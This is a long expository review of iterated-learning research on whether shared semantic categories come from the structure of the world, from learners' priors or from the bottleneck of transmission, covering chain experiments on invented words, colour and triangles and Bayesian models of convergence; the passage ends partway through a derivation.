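# Are human concepts shaped by the world or by the bottleneck of teaching them?

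## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Every human language sorts things into named categories, but the categories differ between languages. Cantonese has a separate word for each of the four grandparents: *yèh* for the father's father, *màh* for the father's mother, *gūng* for the mother's father and *pòh* for the mother's mother. Most varieties of English have only two words, which don't distinguish the mother's side of the family from the father's. This example comes from *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2020). Either system can be explained in one sentence, and a child who has understood it can apply it to a friend's grandparents without further teaching.

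The number of possible category systems grows very fast with the number of things to be sorted. Four people can be divided into groups in only fifteen ways, so finding two tidy systems among them may not be surprising. Carr and colleagues also work with an artificial world of 64 things, where four labels allow $4^{64}$ languages, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. In nearly all of these, neighbouring things get unrelated labels. Real vocabularies for colours, relatives, animals and household objects belong to the small, orderly minority of possible systems. One explanation is that the world itself comes in groups, and people notice them. Another is that every child has to learn the categories afresh from a limited number of examples, so only systems that can be learned that way last.

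### Category systems, concepts and priors

A category system divides a set of things into labelled groups. In the formal version that Carr and colleagues use, each thing belongs to exactly one group, and each group has one label. This version also defines a distance between any two things, so "tidy" can be defined precisely. A tidy, or compact, category is one whose members lie close together, without gaps or outliers.

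Two other measures, simplicity and informativeness, apply to a system as a whole. A system is simpler if its shortest full description is shorter, and English is simpler than Cantonese in its terms for grandparents. A system is more informative if a listener who hears a label can recover more closely what the speaker had in mind. Cantonese is more informative here because *gūng* refers to only one of the four grandparents, while *grandfather* could refer to either of two.

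A concept is the mental grouping a learner uses to recognise and reason about things, and it may or may not have its own word. English speakers, for example, can think about maternal grandfathers as a group, although they need two words to mention them. In *Where are the Concepts?*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues survey how psychologists use the term and find broad agreement that concepts are stable units of knowledge in long-term memory, from which people build more complex thoughts.

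A learner's prior, or inductive bias, is the preference it has among possible category systems before it sees any examples. Suppose a child has heard *grandma* only for her mother's mother and for a friend's mother's mother. The word could mean "mother's mother" or "either parent's mother", and both fit. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would weigh the two:

$$P(\text{system} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{system}) \times P(\text{system})$$

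The last term is the prior. It strongly influences which system a person learns from a few examples, but plentiful examples can outweigh it. A prior need not be inborn, because earlier experience also makes some systems easier to learn than others.

Shared categories might come from four sources. The first is world structure, meaning regularities in things themselves, such as features that occur together regardless of who observes them. The second is the learner, since human perception and priors may impose the same groupings on a world that lacks them. The third is the process of passing a category system on, and the fourth is how speakers use it.

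### How a system passes from one learner to the next

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of a previous learner and then supplies the examples for the next. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, treat language as the standard case and birdsong as another. Researchers study the process in chains where each generation is one person or one simulated learner.

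A chain is interesting because the examples are incomplete and the learner has to guess the rest. In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) describes the transmission bottleneck as the limited data from which a child must reconstruct the language of the community.

In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated chains of small neural networks that name 330 colour chips. Each new network learned from 300 examples, drawn at random with repeats. If every chip were equally likely to be drawn, about 40 per cent of them would be missing from a given sample. A language with a separate, unrelated name for every chip would therefore lose about 130 names in one generation. If a name covers 30 chips, the chance that none of them appears is less than one in a trillion,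 but the learner must still guess which unseen chips share that name. A learner who expects similar colours to share a name will guess mostly right if the 30 chips are neighbours, but if they are scattered over the grid, it will guess wrong and the category will break up.

So the bottleneck has no preference of its own. It opens gaps, and the learner's prior fills them.

The pressure is also uneven, because people talk about some things far more than others. Kirby gives the example of English verbs. Children hear common verbs so often that an irregular past tense can survive, whereas a rare verb has to follow the rule. Irregular verbs are in fact concentrated among the common ones.

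The Information Bottleneck (IB) is different from the transmission bottleneck, despite the similar name. It is a mathematical trade-off between the bits a vocabulary uses and the accuracy it achieves, and researchers use it to score a finished category system. Both bottlenecks appear in the work of Carlsson and colleagues. The transmission bottleneck is the limit of 300 examples that one generation receives from the last, while the IB score measures how well the resulting colour words balance bits against accuracy. Even a vocabulary that parents passed on in full would have an IB score.

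### Changing one thing at a time

If the four sources are distinct, it should be possible in principle to vary one, hold the others fixed, and see whether the categories change.

If categories follow the structure of the world, then moving the clusters of similar things in the world should move the categories, even when the learners and the teaching stay the same. Perfors and Navarro (2011) tested this on a small scale in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*. Chains of people learned words for squares that varied in size and shade. Some chains saw squares with a gap in the range of sizes, others saw a gap in the range of shades, and the final words tended to follow the gap. If they had not followed it, that would have counted against the world as a source of the categories.

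Changing the learner is harder because nobody can give an adult new eyes or a new prior, so researchers study infants, other species and machines instead. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, observe that experimenters can change which colour categories people learn but not the colour space itself. To study the effect of the space, they look to computer models, which can run on a warped colour space, and to comparison across languages. If categories come from the learner, two kinds of learner should settle on different ones even when they face the same world, see the same number of examples and have the same need to communicate.

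Widening the bottleneck so that learners see more examples does not always make systems less tidy, even though someone who has seen nearly everything can copy nearly anything. Kirby and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, each learner picks a system at random, with probabilities set by Bayes' rule. After enough generations, the chain of learners produces each system with exactly the probability the prior gives it, whatever the bottleneck's width. At most, the width changes how quickly the chain gets there. In the second, each learner picks the most probable system. These chains exaggerate the prior, more so when examples are few, so a weak preference in individuals can become a strong pattern in the population.

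The bottleneck adds something only in the second case. In the first, the chain just reveals what the learners already preferred, so it would be misleading to call the bottleneck a separate influence. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard it as unsettled which case holds for people, and they note that no comparable theorem establishes where a chain of neural networks ends up.

A final test would remove conversation, so that learners still pass on words but never have to make themselves understood. If useful distinctions survive because of communication, they should then start to merge, since a language with one word for everything is very easy to learn, though useless. A milder test would keep conversation but change communicative need, which is how often speakers have to refer to each thing. Speakers should then make more distinctions among the things they mention most. Carlsson and colleagues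 ran their networks with conversation only, with transmission only and with both, and the combination matched human colour naming most clearly.

### Enough to produce a pattern, or required for it

Most of the published evidence shows that some factor is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say this of their own field, where almost every explanation they review shows sufficiency and none shows necessity. By sufficient they mean that the factor alone separates the systems found in real languages from possible systems that no language has. A factor is necessary if a model that contains all the factors misplaces that boundary when that factor is removed.

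Their example of the trouble is words such as *many*, *some* and *few*. If many dogs barked loudly, then many dogs barked. *Few* supports the reverse inference: if few dogs barked, then few dogs barked loudly. Simple words of this type seem always to support inference in one direction or the other, or to combine two meanings that do. No language is known to have a simple word meaning "an even number of", which supports neither. Neural networks find the regular meanings easier to learn, iterated learning can turn random meanings into regular ones, and languages that better balance simplicity and informativeness have more regular meanings. Each of these is an adequate explanation, and the separate studies give no way to choose among them.

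The factors are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Simple systems tend to be easy to learn, systems that are easy to learn survive transmission, and efficient systems also tend to be simple. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose a "dissociation design", which removes one factor at a time while controlling for the rest. They warn that researchers have to decide in advance which unattested systems they will compare with the real ones, or they can end up choosing the comparison that suits their theory. They also warn that adult volunteers already have the biases under study, because they speak a language that has the pattern. The answer may also differ between concepts of colour and concepts of kinship.

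### The trouble with evidence from words

A further problem with nearly all of this research is that the question is about concepts, but most of the data are about words. The World Color Survey (WCS), the largest source on colour categories, records how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colour chips. People in chain experiments type labels. When such a chain ends with two words for 36 squares, the last participant can presumably still see that the squares differ.

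Psychologists have often treated the words of their own language as a list of human concepts. Malt and colleagues think vocabularies differ too much for this to be right. For example, English separates *in* from *on*, but the Korean verb *kkita*, used for fitting things tightly together, covers some cases of each, and other Korean verbs cover loose containment and loose support. If words reveal concepts directly, English and Korean speakers must have different basic concepts. The alternative is that the concepts are largely shared and the words are a poor guide to them. Malt and colleagues also allow for a middle position, in which no single language's words match concepts but patterns across many languages still reveal something about how people understand a domain.

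In 1999, Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman, Silvia Gennari, Meiyi Shi and Yuan Wang showed photographs of 60 ordinary household containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese, and asked them to name each object. For each language, they grouped the objects by their most common name. The English names made seven groups, the largest being 19 jars, 16 bottles and 15 containers. The Spanish names made fifteen groups. The largest, *frasco*, covered 28 objects, while *botella*, the dictionary translation of "bottle", covered only three. The Mandarin names made five groups, and the largest, *píng*, covered 40 objects.

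The speakers also sorted the photographs into piles by how alike the objects were, and the three groups agreed closely even though their languages named the objects differently. Naming was still not arbitrary, since objects that people judged very similar tended to share a name in each language. The languages seem to have differed mainly in how far they extended a name beyond these clusters.

Later studies found the same gap elsewhere. Malt and colleagues cite work on Belgian speakers of French and Dutch, again with containers, and a comparison of 17 languages in which people sorted colours much more alike than they named them. Korean and English speakers also differed less in how they remembered locations than in how they described them. However, Mandarin requires classifiers, small words that mark what kind of thing a noun refers to, and these slightly affected how speakers judged objects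 in two of several tasks.

A difference in labels is therefore weak evidence of a difference in concepts. Likewise, if labels are tidier at the end of a chain, the labels have changed, but people may or may not see the objects differently. The container study does not show where the shared understanding comes from, however. The speakers had similar eyes and similar uses for jars, so their agreement could come from the objects or from the people. The objects are also an awkward test of world structure, because the manufacturers who shaped them already had concepts of what a container is for.

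Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore want evidence about a domain's structure that does not depend on its vocabulary, such as what infants and animals can tell apart or how similar people judge things to be. Such evidence exists for colour and number, but is less certain for kinship. Family relationships are real, but it is still an open question whether Cantonese and English speakers think of their grandparents in the same way, apart from the words they use for them.

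## What happens to categories when each learner teaches the next?

Chain experiments are older than the theory of iterated learning. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had each person in a chain copy the previous person's drawing from memory. As Kirby and colleagues recount, the drawings could drift towards conventional pictures because people drew what they expected to have seen. Later researchers ran similar chains in which chimpanzees or children passed on one of two ways to open a puzzle box. Both species copied faithfully, but a choice between two techniques leaves little room for anything new to develop. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, therefore used a small invented language instead of a box.

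### One generation, step by step

The language has words for 27 pictures. Each picture shows a square, a circle or a triangle in black, blue or red, and an arrow indicates whether the shape moves horizontally, bounces or spirals. Every combination occurs once, so the pictures don't fall into clusters. At the start, each picture has its own random label of two to four syllables.

The computer picks 14 of the pictures at random for training and holds back the other 13. The first participant, who believes she is learning an alien language, sees a label for one second and then the label with its picture for five more. In each of three rounds, she goes through the 14 pairs twice and then takes a test. In the final test, she types the word she thinks the alien would use for each of the 27 pictures, including the 13 held back from training.

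Her 27 answers become the language of the first generation. The computer divides them at random into new sets of 14 and 13, and the second participant learns from the set of 14.

Nobody told the participants that their words came from another person, and none of them guessed. Many didn't notice that the test included unfamiliar pictures. They were trying to reproduce the language, so if it became more orderly, they probably didn't do that on purpose.

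### From 27 words to a handful

Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten people. The number of different words fell from 27 to two, four, five and four.

To measure copying errors, they counted the letters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another, and divided by the length of the longer word. *Tupin* and *tupim* differ in one letter out of five, so the distance between them is 0.2. The error at generation $i$ is the average of these distances over all 27 pictures:

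$$E(i) = \frac{1}{27}\sum_{m=1}^{27} \frac{LD(s_i^m,\, s_{i-1}^m)}{\max[\text{len}(s_i^m),\, \text{len}(s_{i-1}^m)]}$$

Here $s_i^m$ is the word that generation $i$ used for picture $m$, and $LD$ is the number of letter changes. The score runs from 0 for a perfect copy to 1 for words with nothing in common. It fell by about 0.75 on average between the first and last generations. Late in some chains, participants reproduced every label exactly, including those for the 13 pictures missing from their training.

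A smaller vocabulary can't explain this by itself, because a learner can name the unseen pictures correctly only if each word also covers pictures that have something in common.

To test for structure, Kirby and colleagues counted how many features differed between each pair of pictures and measured how different their words were. They then checked whether the two differences rose together more than they would if the same words were shuffled at random among the pictures. By the last generation, the languages were significantly more structured than the random ones at the start.

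One chain shows how the categories formed. By the fourth generation, *tuge* named everything that moved horizontally, while the other words followed no clear pattern. By the sixth, *poi* named most spiralling things, except that spiralling triangles and squares were called *tupin* if blue and *tupim* if red. A generation later, only the blue triangle and the red square remained exceptions. By the eighth, all spiralling things were called *poi*, and bouncing things had a separate word for each shape. The system then stayed the same to the end of the chain.

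The last exceptions were vulnerable because each covered a single picture, which had a 48 per cent chance of being held back from the next learner.

### A filter on ambiguous words

These languages were easy to learn, but some would have been nearly useless in conversation, because a single word had come to cover almost every picture. Kirby and colleagues ran a second experiment with four new chains, changing only how the training set was chosen. If a word in the set applied to several pictures, the computer kept one of them at random and held back the rest. A participant could still use one word for many pictures, but the next learner would see it with only one.

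| Experiment | Chain | Words at start | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| No filter | 2 | 27 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| No filter | 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| No filter | 4 | 27 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Filter | 1 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Filter | 2 | 27 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Filter | 3 | 27 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Filter | 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 23 |

With the filter, the vocabularies stayed much larger, but copying errors still fell by about 0.43. This time, the words had become easier to learn because they had reusable parts. In their 2014 review, Kirby and colleagues reproduce part of one such language, which kept the colour categories as pieces of words. In it, *ne-* meant black and *la-* blue, *-ho-* meant circle and *-ki-* triangle, and *-plo* meant bouncing and *-pilu* spiralling. A learner who knew the parts could work out that a blue bouncing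 circle was *lahoplo* without having seen one.

Beckner et al. (2017), in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, reanalysed the data from the four chains and found that this kind of word structure rose and then seemed to fall, which they put down to chance in a small sample. They ran 24 new chains online, also for ten generations. Structure rose again but this time levelled off, so the main result looks sound.

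Another objection is that participants may simply have reproduced habits from their own language. Kirby and colleagues reply that those habits alone could not explain why one experiment produced broad labels and the other produced word parts. The participants couldn't have known about the filter, and their task was otherwise the same, which is good evidence that the filter made the difference. Their native language could still have influenced them, though, because a speaker of English already knows both broad words, such as *bird*, and words made of parts, such as *blackbird*.

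### Invented words for colours

The 27 pictures were an artificial domain, so nobody could compare the results with the categories of real languages, but colour allows that comparison. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) used the 330 chips of the World Color Survey, shown on a calibrated screen. They ran 20 chains of 13 generations, four for each vocabulary size from two to six terms, and began each chain with a random division of the chips. Ten more chains began with the chips divided into bands of hue or lightness, to test whether the starting point still mattered by the end.

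Each participant saw six labelled examples per term, or between 12 and 36 of the 330 chips. The examples stayed on the screen while the participant chose a term for every chip, so the difficulty was almost entirely in generalising from a few examples rather than remembering them.

To compare two colour systems $C$ and $C'$, Xu and colleagues used a measure called variation of information:

$$VI(C, C') = H(C) + H(C') - 2I(C; C')$$

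$H$ is the entropy of a system, or how uncertain one is about the term for a randomly chosen chip. $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing a chip's term in one system reduces uncertainty about its term in the other. If two systems divide the chips the same way, the distance is zero, even if they share no words.

The random divisions quickly became more regular, and their average distance from the WCS languages fell significantly. From the fourth generation onwards, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the chains' distance from the WCS languages and those languages' distance from one another, so by this measure the invented systems fell within the normal range of human variation. With three terms, the chains tended to produce dark, light and red categories, as languages with three colour terms usually do.

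Xu and colleagues tested whether the final systems were closer to real languages than a random scatter only because they divided the colours into neat blocks. They shifted the systems along the hue axis, so that the categories kept their sizes and shapes but covered different colours. The shifted systems matched the WCS significantly less well, so the participants had put boundaries at particular hues and had not merely grouped neighbouring chips.

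### Did the participants just use English?

All the participants spoke English and might have taken the invented words as substitutes for *red*, *green* and so on. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues made it clear that the language was new and allowed at most six terms. English has eleven basic colour terms, so participants had to divide the colours in an unfamiliar way.

Xu and colleagues also asked nine English speakers to sort the same chips using only *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. The nine speakers' groupings matched one another much more closely than they matched the systems from the chains. The researchers concluded that people in the chains had not simply applied English categories.

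That conclusion is fair, but the test is weak at detecting subtler influence. Sixteen of the 20 chains had fewer than six terms, so they could not have matched a six-term English system exactly, however much English affected them. A participant with three terms might still have merged English categories and kept some of their boundaries. Xu and colleagues accept that a proper control would need speakers of many languages, including those of non-industrial societies, and they compare the effort to that of the WCS. Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the chains in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, and they still give this limitation as a reason to study other domains too.

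### Triangles with no obvious boundaries

In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017) raised a more general doubt about the method. In the 2008 study, the experimenters had already divided the pictures by shape, colour and motion, and the learners may only have copied those divisions into their words. In the colour study, participants knew how many terms to use. Neither study shows what happens when nobody supplies the divisions.

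The stimuli were triangles made by joining three random points in a square, with a dot marking one corner. About $6 \times 10^{15}$ such triangles are possible, and they vary continuously in size, shape, position and rotation. English words such as *isosceles* and *obtuse* are of little use for sorting random triangles by eye.

Participants learned labels for 48 triangles and then named 96 that they had not seen in training, so every answer required them to generalise. Of these 96, 48 were freshly generated and became the next person's training set. The other 48 were the same for everyone, so the researchers could compare generations directly.

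In the first experiment, with four chains of ten people, the number of words for the common set fell from 48 random ones to six or seven in three chains and to one, *mika*, in the fourth. Copying errors also fell but stayed fairly high, because two people can learn the same word and still disagree about where it stops applying.

Carr and colleagues tested whether the words followed visible similarities by asking people who had not learned the language to rate how similar the triangles in a pair looked. In the three chains that kept more than one word, similar triangles increasingly had similar words. The last language in one chain had about five main categories. *Fod* was for large open triangles, *muaki* for smaller open ones, *fama* for medium thin ones, *pama* for smaller thin ones, and a group of words beginning with *kazi-* for extremely thin ones. Most of these categories formed a single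 connected region on a map of the ratings, though not always a rounded one. The exact boundaries differed from chain to chain.

So categories formed even though the experimenters had not drawn any boundaries or fixed the number of words. This is better evidence than the 2008 study provided that chains can create divisions as well as copy them.

### Keeping more words in use

The second triangle experiment added a rule that participants could use each word for no more than three of the triangles they passed on, so they had to pass on at least 16 different words. Given the 2008 result, Carr and colleagues expected words with reusable parts. They found no evidence of these, and even the categories were weak. Average copying error fell only from 80 to 66 per cent. In the most structured language, participants seemed to keep about five broad groups and satisfy the rule by varying the spelling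 within each.

Carr and colleagues suggest that the 2008 filter may have worked only because the pictures already had a few distinct features, each of which could get its own syllable. But the two limits also differed somewhat. Participants didn't know about the 2008 filter, which left one picture per word. In the triangle experiment, an on-screen message told people to choose another word, and three triangles could still share one.

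In the third experiment, pairs of people learned the language, and then one partner used it to describe a triangle that the other had to find among six. This gave people a reason to keep words distinct. Vocabularies were generally larger than in the first experiment, and error fell from 80 to 50 per cent. Later pairs understood each other better, although even the best pair chose correctly in only 46 of 96 trials.

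Two of the four chains also developed meaningful word parts. In one, *piku* tended to mark small or thin triangles. Words that began and ended with it usually meant very thin ones, and the three thinnest were called *pikupiku*. These patterns had many exceptions, and many participants couldn't explain how their language worked. The contrast with the second experiment suggests that a rule against repeating words does not adequately replace the need to be understood.

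### Stimuli, learners or bottleneck?

Transmission alone turned random labels into compact categories that the next person could learn. The reason these particular categories appeared is less clear.

The stimuli can't be the whole reason, because learners also bring their own preferences, wherever they got them. In the 2008 experiment, colour, shape and motion each had three values in every possible combination, so the set of pictures gave no reason to ignore one feature more than another. Yet all four chains without the filter lost their colour distinctions, and one participant remarked that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues connect this with the shape bias, a known tendency to expect words to refer to the shapes of things. In the triangle chains, participants mostly ignored position and rotation, and so did the people who only rated similarity.

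The bottleneck's contribution is less clear, because none of the three studies varied the number of examples while holding everything else constant. The evidence that the bottleneck matters comes mainly from computer models. Kirby reports that in simulations, reusable word parts develop faster when learners see less of the language, up to a limit.

New generations may not be necessary for this kind of structure either. In an earlier study, pairs of people who kept talking about the same items settled on unrelated words, and reusable parts appeared only when new pairs took over the language. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, had groups of four talk in changing pairs about a growing set of items. Their words developed reusable parts without any new learners. Raviv and colleagues argue that having several partners and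 a growing set of things to name makes unrelated words too hard to remember. If so, the structure depends on having to generalise from limited experience, and being taught by a previous generation is only one way that happens.

The two best-known studies also interpret their chains differently. Kirby and colleagues describe a language adapting to pass through the bottleneck. Xu and colleagues use almost the same procedure to reveal learners' biases, and they cite the proof that some chains simply reproduce the prior. A sceptic could say the learners contained the structure all along. Kirby answers that, in simulations with the same kind of learner, changing the bottleneck or the set of things to be named changes how the language evolves. But simulated learners may not choose among category systems as people do, and the results from the human chains in these studies fit either account.

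## Do the categories at the end of a chain depend on the world or only on the learners?

Xu and colleagues treated the end of a colour chain as a record of its learners' preferences for a mathematical reason. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that for one kind of learner, the languages at the end of a long chain depend only on the learners' prior, not on the starting language. The world doesn't appear in this result, which is odd if people form categories by noticing clusters in things.

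### Why the chain ends at the prior

In this model, each learner uses Bayes' rule to work out the posterior, which is the probability of each possible language given the previous learner's data. The learner then adopts one language at random, with a chance equal to its posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish call this sampling. They considered it plausible partly because people in many experiments spread their guesses in proportion to the probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable option.

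What a learner hears depends on her teacher's language but not on any earlier one, so the sequence of languages is what mathematicians call a Markov chain. If the teacher speaks language $j$, the probability that the learner adopts language $i$ is

$$P(h_n = i \mid h_{n-1} = j) = \sum_{d} P(h_n = i \mid d)\, P(d \mid h_{n-1} = j)$$

where the sum covers every set of data $d$ that a speaker of $j$ might produce.

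Now suppose that the teacher's chance of speaking each language already equals its prior probability. The learner's chance of adopting language $i$ is then

$$\sum_d P(i \mid d) \sum_j P(d \mid j) P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d) P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i) P(i) = P(i)$$

The sum over $j$ gives the overall probability of the data, $P(d)$. Bayes' rule then lets us replace $P(i \mid d)P(d)$ with $P(d \mid i)P(i)$. A speaker of $i$ must produce some data, so the probabilities $P(d \mid i)$ add up to one over all $d$, leaving the prior, $P(i)$. So if one generation matches the prior, the next one will too.

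This explains why a chain stays at the prior once it is there, but not why it gets there. To explain that, Griffiths and Kalish use a standard result about Markov chains. If a chain can get from any language to any other, and doesn't cycle through them at regular intervals, its long-run probabilities don't depend on where it started. Occasional errors by speakers are usually enough to meet this condition. The condition fails if learners copy two different languages perfectly, because a chain that reaches either of them never leaves.

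Intuitively, the first learner's data are a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every learner's choice. The chain keeps moving between languages, and in the long run it spends 80 per cent of its generations on a language whose prior probability is 0.8.

### An example with two languages

Suppose there are two languages, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Speakers of A produce the signal "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, and speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears one signal.

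If she hears "a", her posterior for A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.973$$

If she hears "b", the same calculation gives 0.308. A speaker of A usually says "a", so the next learner adopts A with probability $0.9 \times 0.973 + 0.1 \times 0.308 = 0.906$. A learner taught by a speaker of B adopts A with probability 0.374.

In each generation, then, about 9 per cent of the chains at A switch to B, and about 37 per cent of those at B switch to A. When 80 per cent of chains are at A, the switches balance, because about 7 per cent of all chains move in each direction. If the share at A is higher or lower than 80 per cent, the gap shrinks to about 0.53 of its size with each generation.

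If each learner hears two signals instead, she is more likely to identify her teacher's language, so chains switch less often and the gap falls only to about 0.76 of its previous size. The table shows a large number of chains that all begin with a speaker of B.

| Generations after the first speaker | Chains at A, one signal | Chains at A, two signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 19% |
| 2 | 57% | 34% |
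| 3 | 68% | 45% |
| 5 | 77% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 75% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% |

The bottleneck determines how fast a chain converges, but not what it converges to. Many laboratory chains stop after about ten generations, so two experiments with different bottlenecks could give different results even if both would eventually reach the prior.

Kalish, Griffiths and a colleague tested the theory on students. Each participant saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height of the vertical bar that went with it. Participants got feedback during training but not in the final test, and each person's test answers became the next person's training examples. The researchers started eight chains from each of four rules: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs. After nine generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line and three on a falling one, while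 one had not settled. Earlier studies had found that people learn rising lines most easily, which is independent evidence for the preference the chains revealed. However, the sample is too small to show whether chains produce each rule exactly as often as the prior predicts.

The proof also assumes that all learners have the same prior and know how often speakers make errors. It gives each learner one teacher, although Griffiths and Kalish show that a very large population ends up the same way if everyone learns from a randomly chosen member. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* recounts that when Navarro and colleagues mixed learners with different biases in one chain, the stronger biases prevailed, in a way that was hard to trace back to individuals. In a mixed population, the final languages may therefore be a poor guide to what a typical learner prefers.

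### Learners who always choose the likeliest language

A learner who wants the best chance of matching her teacher should always choose the language with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish point out that many earlier simulations of iterated learning used some version of this rule, and it gives very different results from sampling.

In the example with one signal, a learner who hears "a" now always chooses A, and one who hears "b" always chooses B. Teachers of either language produce the misleading signal 10 per cent of the time, so the chain switches equally often in both directions. It spends half its time at each language, and the 80 per cent preference for A has disappeared.

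With two signals, a matching pair still decides the choice. But a mixed pair, one "a" and one "b", is equally probable under either language, so the learner falls back on her prior and chooses A. A speaker of A loses the next learner only by producing two misleading signals, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A speaker of B loses the next learner after two misleading signals or a mixed pair, or 19 per cent of the time. The long-run share of A is therefore

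$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.01} = 95\%$$

If the prior for A were just 0.51, the figure would still be 95 per cent, because the prior only breaks ties here and a slight preference breaks them as well as a large one. With a prior of exactly 0.5 and ties broken at random, A's share would go back to 50 per cent.

A narrower bottleneck doesn't always magnify the preference more. In this example, one signal magnifies it less than two do, because a single signal never leaves a tie. The magnification depends on how often the data fail to separate the languages.

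Griffiths and Kalish obtain the same effect by letting two languages agree about some objects. Each language has a single word, which speakers use for some objects and not for others. If the languages agree about a share $s$ of the objects that learners encounter, and speakers make errors at rate $\varepsilon$, a learner who sees one object at a time ends up with the preferred language with probability

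$$\frac{s + (1-s)\varepsilon}{s + 2(1-s)\varepsilon}$$

With agreement on half the objects and a 5 per cent error rate, this is again about 95 per cent. The strength of the prior doesn't appear in the formula, unless it is so strong that the learner ignores contrary evidence. Real category systems often agree about many things, so several systems will often fit a learner's few examples equally well.

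Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006) worked out what happens with more languages in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Each language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes. In the example from the University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 13 pre-reading* (2015), the meanings are verbs and the classes are ways of forming the past tense. A completely regular language, written *aaaa*, uses the same class for every verb, while a completely irregular one, written *abcd*, uses a different class for each.

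There are 256 languages of this sort. Dowman and colleagues gave learners a slight preference for regularity, with any one *aaaa* language having a prior 1.7 times that of any one *abcd* language. Learners always chose the most likely language, and speakers picked a wrong class 5 per cent of the time. The shares below are the long-run probability that Dowman and colleagues report for a single language of each type, multiplied by the number of languages of that type.

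| Type | Number of languages | Prior | 10 examples | 6 examples | 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aaaa* | 4 | 2.3% | 58.0% | 70.0% | 83.6% |
| *aaab* | 48 | 21.4% | 35.7% | 27.2% | 15.8% |
| *aabb* | 36 | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| *aabc* | 144 | 53.4% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| *abcd* | 24 | 8.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Completely regular languages have 2.3 per cent of the prior, but learners who see three examples end up with a regular language more than 80 per cent of the time. In this model, a narrower bottleneck magnifies learners' preference for regular languages because it leaves more languages that fit the data. Learners still need some preference to begin with. When Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior probability, regular languages had no advantage.

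If the classes are labels, *aaaa* is a system with one word for everything. The model is therefore somewhat like the 2008 chains, in which vocabularies shrank, but it leaves out the visible features that people used to group the pictures.

Griffiths and Kalish compared samplers with learners who chose the most likely language, using a model with four meanings and four signals. In four languages, parts of each signal matched parts of its meaning, while 256 languages assigned signals arbitrarily. When the structured languages had half the total prior probability, samplers used them about half the time, however many examples they saw. With a 5 per cent error rate, learners who chose the most likely language used only structured languages if they saw one or two examples. Arbitrary languages began to appear with three examples and were more common with ten.

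Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals. If so, a pattern found in every language is poor evidence of a strong inborn preference for it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* goes further and suggests that the strength of a universal may be unrelated to the strength of the bias behind it. If a weak bias produces the same languages as a strong one, natural selection will do little to strengthen it, and the genes involved can drift.

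All this depends on learners choosing the most probable language. If they instead sample languages in proportion to their probability, a strong universal still needs a strong prior. Whether people's priors favour simple systems or informative ones is a separate question.

### Bringing the world back in

Neither kind of learner in these models has any expectations about which objects she'll see. A language determines an object's label but not how likely the object is to appear, so seeing an unlabelled object gives her no evidence about which language is right. Perfors and Navarro questioned this assumption. A learner who thinks that words separate dark squares from light ones may also expect squares to come in dark and light groups. If so, seeing a collection of squares with no medium greys gives her evidence for that division before anyone has named any of them.

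Suppose that learners start with a probability of 0.8 for sorting squares by size and 0.2 for sorting them by shade. Suppose also that every sample of squares is twelve times as probable if the shade system is right. After looking at the squares, but before hearing any words, a learner gives the shade system a probability of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 12}{0.2 \times 12 + 0.8} = 0.75$$

A chain of samplers will then spend 75 per cent of its time on the shade system instead of 20 per cent. The learners have the same initial prior as before, but their world is different.

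In general, let $x$ be the sample of objects that a learner sees and $Q(x)$ the probability that the world supplies that sample. Perfors and Navarro show that the long-run probability of language $h$ is approximately

$$\pi(h) \approx \sum_x P(h \mid x)\, Q(x)$$

This is what learners would believe after seeing objects without labels, averaged over the samples the world provides. The derivation resembles the earlier one. If $y$ stands for the labels, and the teacher's language has probability $P(h \mid x)$, then the learner's chance of adopting $h'$ is

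$$\sum_x Q(x) \sum_y P(h' \mid x, y) \sum_h P(y \mid x, h) P(h \mid x) = \sum_x Q(x) P(h' \mid x)$$

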